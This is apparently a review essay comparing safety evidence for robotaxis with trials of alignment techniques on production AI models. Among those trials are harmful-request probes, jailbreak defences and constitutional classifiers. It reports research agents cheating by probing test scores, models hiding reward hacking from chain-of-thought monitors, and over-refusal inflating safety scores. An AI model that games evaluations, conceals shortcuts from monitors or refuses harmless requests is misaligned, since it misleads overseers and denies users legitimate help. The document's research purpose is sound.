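Uber's converted Volvo came with an automatic emergency brake, a technology that regulators have begun to require on new cars. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash and found that the brake would have prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Like the controller that supervisors switched off in the invented factory, the brake was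 a proven protection that was not in use.

The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was watching a television show on her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Supervisors could have used the in-car video to check whether operators were paying attention, but they rarely did.

Uber's safety documents covered little of this. The NTSB found that the division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager, although its operator training addressed some risks. Uber published its first public safety report in November 2018, eight months after the crash. By then it had removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's automatic braking active and gone back to two operators, none of which required new research.

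### San Francisco, 2023: a safe manoeuvre in the wrong place

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis without a human driver who could be blamed for a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

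Pulling over is a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition, the safest state available to a car that can't continue. A robotaxi that stops in the middle of the road after a minor collision can cause another crash or block an ambulance, and San Francisco officials had complained about Cruise cars blocking traffic. Cruise's software was therefore supposed to pull over after a minor collision and stay put after a serious one.

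Exponent, an engineering consultancy investigating for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken the frontal impact for a side impact. It had also lost track of the pedestrian, although a side camera still showed her legs. The manoeuvre worked as designed, but it depended on the assumption that nobody was under the car.

Cruise, unlike Uber, had published safety documents before its crash. General Motors issued a report in 2018 that followed a federal list of topics, including fallback manoeuvres and behaviour after a crash. But none of Cruise's public documents seems to have considered a person trapped under the car. The company's full safety case was not public.

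When Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change the software, it estimated that a similar event with a risk of serious injury would occur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about five million miles without a human driver, so road testing could easily have missed the fault. An engineer could have found it without road testing by asking what might be under the car after a collision. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

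Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the industry's safety standards focus on specific, identified hazards and still rely on assumptions made for cars with a human supervisor. Both crashes fit this argument. A human driver who had just hit someone would normally get out and look before moving the car.

### Waymo's crash rates

The strongest evidence in favour of automated driving comes from Waymo, which compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The comparison covers the company's 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

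The last column is a rough calculation from Waymo's figures. It treats the human rate as exact and accounts only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
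| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The range for serious injuries is wide because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. Even the lower end of the range is a large improvement.

The comparisons depend heavily on the human crash rates used. Waymo takes its human rates from police reports and official mileage data, leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The other two comparisons have no such adjustment.

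The choice of city matters more. Waymo's injury rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco (0.67 versus 6.71) and 65% lower in Los Angeles (0.86 versus 2.49). Most of that difference comes from the human rate, since Waymo's rate is similar in both cities.

The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or in old cars with few safety features. Sober drivers in new cars would be harder to beat. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed this in 2024 by comparing injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for recent human-driven models, and still found 90% fewer for Waymo. The comparison also can't fully adjust for the time of day, and it can't show how Waymo's cars perform in snow, because the cities in the data get hardly any.

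Waymo did the main analysis itself. Its researchers published the method and earlier results in peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo submits its crash reports to a federal regulator and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations. This is unusually open, but Hawkins, a transport journalist, reported after Waymo had logged 170 million miles that some safety advocates still considered the data incomplete.

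A more fundamental objection is that averages can hide uneven risk. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical in which robotaxis save 30,000 lives a year but still kill 10,000 people, all of them schoolchildren in the same reckless scenario. Hardly anyone would accept this, even though far fewer people would die overall. Koopman (2024) gives a real but much milder example of uneven risk. San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 robotaxi incidents, 11 of them in the Tenderloin, one of the city's poorest districts.

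### School buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

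Two reasonable features combined to cause the problem. Waymo's software already had a function that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, an August software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software could then classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would set off again to clear the path. The older function had never caused this before the update.

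Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and updated every affected car by 17 November. In December the company formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

By late January, the school district in Austin had documented 23 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses, including some after the company's software recall (Education Week, 2026). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off, but the company refused to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

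One of the later cases had a different cause, an error by a remote assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus on 12 January, then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A better prediction model could not have prevented the Waymo car's violation.

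In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The inquiry, which is still open, covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This could be true even if the incident rate had dropped considerably, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since then is much longer. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that outsiders can't calculate the rate because the total is concealed in the public filing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

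Waymo's crash rates don't reflect these violations, because the cars hit nobody while passing the school buses. Cameras on the buses caught many of the violations. If one of the cars had hit a child, that would have added one crash to 271 million miles of data and barely changed the average.

Waymo has recalled its software for other rare situations too. In 2026 NHTSA published a recall because Waymo's cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, and another NHTSA notice covered cars that entered closed construction zones on freeways. In both cases Waymo restricted where or when its cars drove while it worked on a permanent fix. Owning the whole fleet makes such restrictions practical, since a company that sells cars to the public can't easily keep them all off the freeway.

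### What a safety case adds

Waymo uses a safety case and a set of internal tests to decide whether a new software version is ready for release. It doesn't base that decision on its crash rates, which it uses later to check whether the process worked.

The main standard for such safety cases is UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020. Koopman led the drafting. It provides long lists of hazards and common mistakes to consider, and requires the company to get an independent assessment of the safety case and to keep checking the case's claims after release. It doesn't prescribe a sensor, a following distance or a number of test miles.

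That last requirement is especially useful for problems like the school buses. Suppose a safety case claims that remote assistants correctly identify a stopped school bus at least 99.9% of the time. The wrong answer from Michigan would count against this claim even though nobody was hurt, and a handful of such answers in a thousand requests would show that the claim was false. A company that waited for its injury rate to rise would discover the problem much later.

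A safety case along these lines might also have helped Uber, because the company would have needed evidence that a lone operator stays alert. But this judgement is made after the crash, and Osborne and colleagues criticise this kind of hindsight test. There seems to be no comparison of crash rates between companies that follow UL 4600 and companies that don't. Following the standard is voluntary in most places, and Koopman (2023) asks in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* whether it should remain so.

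Koopman and Widen say a car should be at least as safe as human drivers in comparable conditions, and should not shift risk onto vulnerable people, drive negligently or ignore industry standards. By these criteria, Waymo could have an excellent crash rate and still have a serious problem with school buses, which seems a fairer description of its record than "safe" or "unsafe".

### Which method deserves the credit?

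Waymo's results show that a combination of methods works in commercial use, but not how much each one contributes. Its cars have several kinds of sensor, have no human driver who could be drunk, and operate only in areas the company has prepared for. Its engineers test new software in simulated conflicts and compare it with a model of an attentive, sober human driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) cites PEGASUS and ISO 34502. The citations show that Waymo's engineers knew this work, but not that it prevented any crashes.

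Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. This difference makes sense if many of the remaining crashes are human drivers hitting a Waymo from behind, which a car can do little to prevent. The pattern is consistent with a car that keeps its distance and obeys traffic lights, whether because of a formal rule like RSS, a well-trained neural network or a low speed.

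A company could separate these explanations by randomly assigning two versions of its software, one with a particular method and one without, to similar cars in the same city. This would take a long time with crashes as rare as Waymo's, at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If the method prevented a fifth of them, the test would need roughly 900 million miles, split evenly between the versions, for an 80% chance of a statistically clear result. A company would also be reluctant to remove a protection it believed in. Hard braking and near misses are more frequent and would give an answer sooner, provided they predict real crashes. Simulation is faster still, and engineers can replay the same conflict with and without the method, but the result depends on how realistically the simulated drivers around the car behave.

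## Experiments that repeat alignment results on production models

An AI company can test an alignment technique in days by training two copies of a model, one with the technique and one without, and giving both the same test, whereas comparing two versions of Waymo's software by their injury crashes could take hundreds of millions of miles. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, have published a few trials of alignment techniques this way on versions of their own commercial models, with mixed results.

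### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that do a task better than they can. To study this in advance, researchers use a weak model to train a stronger one and measure how much the weak model's mistakes limit the stronger model's performance.

Suppose the weak model picks the better of two chatbot replies 60% of the time. The strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers, which is its ceiling. After training on the weak model's judgements instead, it reaches 65%. The usual measure is

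performance gap recovered = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

which here is (65 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.25. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small Qwen models with public weights, one about eight times the size of the other. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on pairs of chat replies, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then continued the work. Each could propose a method, train the models, submit predictions for scoring and read the other agents' findings. Anthropic's April 2026 summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, reports that the agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

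The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test set gradually became practice material. Some cheated, for example by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it found cheating, but the 0.97 still comes from data on which the agents had received a great deal of feedback.

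Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to new data, adjusting only the settings. The better one scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers. Its score on judging computer code was 0.47, still about twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. So the methods had already lost some of their effect on new data before anyone tried them on a commercial model.

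### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which replies are more helpful. The improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

According to the full study, the method tried on Sonnet 4 had scored 0.78 on the small models. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method, which scored 0.97, had failed in production, and Anthropic's summary also says that the trial used the agents' most effective method. If the full study is right, nobody tried the 0.97 method on Sonnet 4.

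The method that did go to Sonnet 4 corrects the weak teacher's labels with the strong model's own opinion:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which of two replies is better. Repeat this with different wordings and with the replies in both orders, and record how strongly it leans towards one of them.
2. Estimate how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of example.
3. Combine the teacher's label with the strong model's leaning. Where the teacher seems unreliable, the leaning counts for more.
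4. Train the strong model on the corrected labels, then use its new predictions to correct them again.

On the production data, Sonnet's base model had preferences too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues observed this directly but did not establish why. They suspect that they asked the question badly, because they only had the model choose between the letters A and B. The model might have shown clearer preferences if it had reasoned before answering, but they did not test this.

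They also suggest, more broadly, that the agents' methods tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on. The coding result gives this some support, because the method that failed on code relied heavily on the strong model's judgement before training, and that judgement was much weaker on code than on mathematics. The Sonnet trial may have failed for much the same reason.

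The trial would have been more informative if the researchers had also run the human-tuned methods on Sonnet 4. If those had failed too, the problem would probably be in moving any such method to a production model, whereas if they had worked, it would be in what the agents invented. One method failing in one attempt is still a useful warning, because a score of 0.78 against 0.23 looked like a comfortable margin.

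### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a different job and tested the results more thoroughly (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. These included deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion). Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

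For each kind of behaviour, the agents worked against three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the percentage it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which made it hard to win by exploiting a single benchmark. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so a method that scored 90% on two benchmarks and zero on a third would get zero, compared with 60% for an ordinary average. They also rejected any method that damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

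The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a task) of the gap. They also outscored proposals from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each but could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the improvements carried over to larger models. The best method against deception had closed 82% of the gap on a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. When they applied it to a Gemma model 4.5 times larger, that model also became more honest on a deception benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods for the other nine failures remained effective on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, several of which came from a different developer.

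A separate audit using Petri gave similar results. In Petri, one AI model holds simulated conversations with the model under test and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Another model rates the outcome from 1 (safe) to 10. In three-turn conversations, the rating for deception fell from 7.5 to 5.7. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is only supposed to read, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1.

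Methods with higher benchmark scores did not always produce better audits. A deception method from the middle of the agents' ranking received a rating of 5.4, close to the winner's 5.7. Someone choosing a method for a product might reasonably prefer a simple one from the middle of the ranking.

The study also helps explain what may have gone wrong in April, when the agents improved their methods on a single set of chat data. Chen and colleagues let one team improve its methods on just one prompt injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on a second, but only 2% on a third, and it made the model worse on a fourth. In a larger experiment, three teams each used a different benchmark of whether models refuse harmful requests. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their average change on the others was close to zero.

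### The cost of refusing too much

The researchers also ran the agents for a week on each of two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion weights. The agents had to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once, as scored by Petri. Improving one kind rarely made another much worse, but the easiest way to look safer was to refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

On the smaller of the two models, the highest-scoring method closed 48% of the safety gap, by the study's combined measure. Chen and colleagues rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best method they accepted closed only 22%. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections on this model and 84 of the 90 on the larger one.

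Researchers who measured only harmful answers on a demonstrator would have picked the 48% method. If a company used that method in a product, customers would soon complain that it refused harmless requests.

### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The last experiment in the August study used the model closest to a commercial one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a version saved partway through training. The checkpoint had received some alignment training but had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 could write new training data but not change the training method.

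It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8 after its full alignment training.

The two Anthropic studies thus contain three quite different tests of whether a result carries over.

| | Sonnet 4, April | Larger open models, August | Opus 4.8 checkpoint, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moved to the new model | One finished method | The best method for each failure | Only the search procedure |
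| Stage of the model | Commercial model | Public models | Before most alignment training |
| How the researchers measured success | Held-out preference data | Unseen benchmarks and a separate audit | The same audit that Sonnet 5 used to improve its data |
| Result | 0.5 points, within noise | Methods kept their effect | 65% of the gap closed, against 72% |

April's failure and August's success on Opus came from different kinds of test. In April, a finished method had to work on a new model with new data. In August, Sonnet 5 searched on the Opus checkpoint itself and kept whatever worked there, so the result doesn't show that methods from small models work on large ones. It does suggest that a company may be able to repeat the search on each new model, which could be more practical than relying on an old method. The tasks also differed, since reducing known faults may be easier than learning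 from a poor teacher.

The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of more than 50 noisy scores and comes from the same audit on which Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the model's score. The small-model experiments had used the audit as a separate check, but the Opus experiment had no separate check. The researchers did reject data that made the model refuse more harmless requests or show more signs of recognising the audit, which rules out two easy ways to cheat.

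The winning data contained only about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. This comparison makes the experiment look better than it was, because the checkpoint had already received some alignment training and the full procedure has to deal with many more problems than these ten. No one tested whether the improvement survives further reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Commercial models go through a lot of this training, which might undo the gain.

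### A popular method loses to a simple probe

Google DeepMind researchers ran a different kind of test, comparing sparse autoencoders with a simpler method on a task a company would need done. Many researchers had hoped sparse autoencoders would make language models understandable. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks a model's activations down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept a person would recognise.

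In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether these features help detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They trained detectors on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some disguised in ways the detectors had not seen.

An ordinary linear probe, which reads the activations directly, was almost perfect even on the new requests. A detector using only one autoencoder feature could not fit its own training examples. A detector using about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on the new ones. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

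Another researcher, Sam Marks, disputed what the test had shown. He argued that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not make a detector generalise better than a direct probe, so the autoencoder may not have caused the failure. Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, replied that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications, including this one. The dispute hardly matters to a company that wants a detector, because the direct probe was cheap and performed better.

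Other studies have also weakened the case for sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched several of the autoencoders' apparent successes with simple methods. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data whose true features were known, and three of the four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of them. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for exploring a model, and Smith and colleagues used one to find flaws in their own data.

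### Long inputs to Gemini

The linear probe succeeded on Gemma. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried such probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, and simple designs failed badly. The researchers wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look very similar to legitimate questions about security.

A language model divides its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a list of activations for each. The simplest probe multiplies these activations by weights it has learned, adds up the products to get a score for each token, and averages the scores:

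probe score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations for the n tokens, and w is the list of learned weights. If the average exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the request.

Averaging the probe's token scores works for short requests. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +5, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is zero. A prompt with 50 harmful tokens and 50 others averages +2, so the probe flags it. If the same 50 harmful tokens are in a 100,000-token prompt that is otherwise computer code, the code dilutes their effect, bringing the average down to about −1, and the probe doesn't flag the prompt.

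Kramár and colleagues trained the averaging probe on short prompts. It missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. Long prompts are a realistic case because Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens.

The obvious fix is to replace the average with the highest token score, which is +5 in both of these prompts. The researchers' MultiMax probe finds the highest score for each of several learned patterns and adds them up. It missed only 0.4% of long attacks. But a longer prompt also contains more harmless tokens that could score high by chance. If each harmless token had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so, independently of the rest, a harmless 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.01% of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt about 9% of the time.

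The selected design takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. With equal weights, a run with one stray token at +5 and nine at −1 averages −0.4, which is below the threshold. A run of ten harmful tokens at +5 each still averages +5.

| Detector | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts |
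|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The engineers also trained a probe with a more flexible design on long prompts. It worked about as well as the selected probe, but training it cost 22 times as much. Changing how a probe combined its scores solved most of the problem without that expense.

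The researchers also designed a probe with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the better versions. After about 2,500 attempts, it had produced a probe that relied on maximum scores, like the one they had selected, and performed about as well.

### Combining the probe with a language model

Harmful requests are so rare in live traffic that even a low rate of false alarms matters. At 0.7%, the selected probe would wrongly flag 70,000 of every ten million harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore set the probes' thresholds by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

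A language model is slightly more accurate overall than the probe, but having one read every prompt could double the cost of running the service if it is about as capable as the model it checks. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed. The researchers combined the two by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows prompts that score very low, flags those that score very high, and sends only the ones in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash to check.

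When about 8% of prompts went to the language model, the combination had a lower error rate than either detector alone. One version did better than the language model at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The results are also some evidence that the two detectors don't simply repeat each other's mistakes, although the error margins are wide and overlap for most settings.

Google put probes based on this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses. The method had looked almost finished on a research model, but engineers first had to find and fix a fault that the research data could not reveal. To do so, they had to know how customers use Gemini, because a set of short requests would have given them no reason to test a million tokens of code.

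When Google introduced the probes, the selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation and 42% of harmful requests that another AI model had rewritten to avoid detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against an attacker who keeps adapting. Their study covered what users send to Gemini but not its answers. The error rates come from test sets, some built from real traffic, so they don't measure how many attacks the probes catch in daily use.

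### When the ranking changes with the model

A method can also work on a production model while another that did as well or better on a small model falls behind. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, which compared ways of making models ignore misleading parts of a prompt. They used four open Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

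Consistency training relies on a model often answering correctly when the prompt doesn't steer it toward a wrong answer. The researchers ask a plain question and record the model's answer. They then add a misleading cue, such as a user who says he prefers a wrong answer, and train the model to give its original answer. Each model supplies its own training examples, so they don't go out of date when the company switches to a more capable model.

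This reduced sycophancy on Gemini as well as the Gemma models, without lowering scores on a general knowledge test. It also worked against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Irpan, Turner and colleagues report that Gemini's rate of complying with one set of harmful requests fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

The comparison method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It was extremely effective against sycophancy on the smallest Gemma model but did worst of all the methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A team with access only to the small model could easily have recommended it.

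Consistency training assumes that the model's answer to the plain question is good. If that answer is already bad, the training may reinforce the fault. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites experiments by Africa and Mani in which this kind of training made existing misalignment worse. Chen and colleagues cited that finding as a reason to have their agents work on all ten failures together when they trained the Opus checkpoint.

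### Which trials become public

These studies include only four trials on Claude or Gemini, all run by the companies that own the models. Four trials are too few to estimate a success rate, and there is no reason to think the companies published every trial they ran.

Selective publication can make safety techniques appear to work on production models much more often than they do. Suppose half of all attempts to move a technique to a production model succeed, and companies publish every success but only one failure in five. Of 100 attempts, outsiders would see 50 successes and 10 failures, and conclude that 83% succeed.

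Wen and colleagues write that researchers usually publish their final successes and leave out promising ideas that failed. They describe their own failed trial on Sonnet 4 in one paragraph of a long report, with too little detail for anyone to repeat it. Smith and colleagues published their negative results as an informal post because they did not think the material suited a paper. Both teams deserve credit for publishing their failures, and the forum that hosted the post featured it partly because the results were negative.

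The opposite bias is also possible. A company may keep a successful technique secret because it gives an advantage over competitors, or because describing a detector would help people evade it. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

Before training a model, each of Chen and colleagues' agents had to write a short description of its method, which it could not change after seeing the result. The researchers could then count all 1,601 methods, including the failures and the 39 in which they caught an agent cheating. If companies kept similar records whenever they tried a published technique on a production model, and released at least the totals, outsiders could calculate how often such techniques work.

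## Records of safety measures in AI models on the market

A trial on Claude or Gemini can show that a technique works on a commercial model, but the company may decide not to use it, or drop it a year later. To find out which measures companies use, outsiders depend on system cards (documents that companies publish about a new model's tests and safeguards), incident reports and a few outside reviews. Companies write most of this material themselves, and it is incomplete. One safety measure has a fairly complete public history, from its prototype to its successor.

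### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that check what users ask Claude and what Claude answers, and block exchanges on subjects such as biological weapons. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to block. It might allow an explanation of how vaccines work but not instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, turned such rules into classifiers roughly as follows:

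1. Write the rules for harmful and permissible content.
2. Have a language model generate large numbers of example requests and answers for each rule.
3. Vary the examples, for instance by translating them, so that the classifiers don't come to depend on particular wording.
4. Add a large pool of harmless requests and answers, to reduce false alarms.
5. Train one classifier on requests and another on answers. The second reads each answer while Claude is writing it and can stop it partway.

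Generating training data from rules suits a commercial product because researchers don't have to wait for real examples of dangerous requests, which are rare. When a new danger appears, they can add a rule, generate new data and retrain.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) summarizes the company's work on a safeguard aimed mainly at universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get past a model's refusals on many different questions. It reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing, so few companies would have put it in a product. An updated version was much more practical, raising refusals of harmless requests by 0.38% and, according to Anthropic's later account, computing costs by 23.7%.

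However, the thousands of hours of attacks were on the prototype. Anthropic's first evidence that the updated version was about as robust came from synthetic tests. Participants in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, found one universal jailbreak against the classifiers.

Anthropic began running classifiers of this kind on a commercial model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The classifiers covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This narrow scope reduces false alarms, because most customers never ask about anything close to these subjects.

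### Cutting the cost

Engineering work continued after adoption. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the successor, states that computing overhead and refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the 2025 system.

The classifier now evaluates an answer together with the conversation that led to it, since a list of quantities can look harmless without the question. A check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. The system also includes linear probes, similar to those Google put into Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the finished system refuses 0.05% of production traffic and uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic.

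The table follows the design through these steps, with the computing cost of the previous generation set at 100.

| Design | Computing cost | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check first, expensive check for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probes | 3.5 | 0.050% |

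On its own, the first change would have made the method better but harder to sell, because it made the classifiers more expensive. The final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running Claude, compared with 23.7% for the previous generation.

The refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the previous generation had already reached 0.073% by the time of this comparison. Most of the reduction therefore seems to have come from improvements to the old design, unless the two samples of traffic were very different. The final system refuses slightly more than the version without probes, which looks like a reasonable trade-off for cutting computation by another factor of eight.

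A refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals in ten million requests. If 100 of the ten million requests are harmful, as in the earlier example of a detector in live use, then at least 98% of the refusals are of harmless requests, even if the system catches every harmful one. Anthropic can accept this because the refusals affect only one request in 2,000 and the harm the system guards against is extreme.

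Testers attacked the new system for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Like the hackers' failure to take over Boeing's helicopter, this result is encouraging but doesn't give a failure rate. Anthropic measured refusals in live traffic, but its evidence on attacks comes from people it asked to attack the system. Attacks that succeed in ordinary use may go unnoticed and uncounted.

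Anthropic adopted the classifiers, kept them and made them far cheaper to run within a year. Few of the robotics demonstrators have a comparable record. It helped that Anthropic had invented the classifiers and also owned the product, so it could measure their cost on its own customers' requests.

### When the reward depends on the reasoning

Other safety measures rely on what a model writes before it answers. Current models usually work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, which developers read or have another model read to catch misbehaviour. A common example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the job. A model that has to repair a program, for instance, might change the test so that the broken program passes.

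Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about taking a shortcut can learn to leave the shortcut out of its reasoning and take it anyway. The usual advice since then has been not to use the chain of thought in determining the reward.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning as well. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like progress to anyone who read only the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

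*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage from Google's safety report, which also gives a 26% rise in signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions. Suppose the run began with 100 shortcuts, 11 of which the model didn't mention. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the run would end with 126, about 46 of them unmentioned. A monitor that relies on the model's own account would then miss about four times as many as before.

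After Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the other run.

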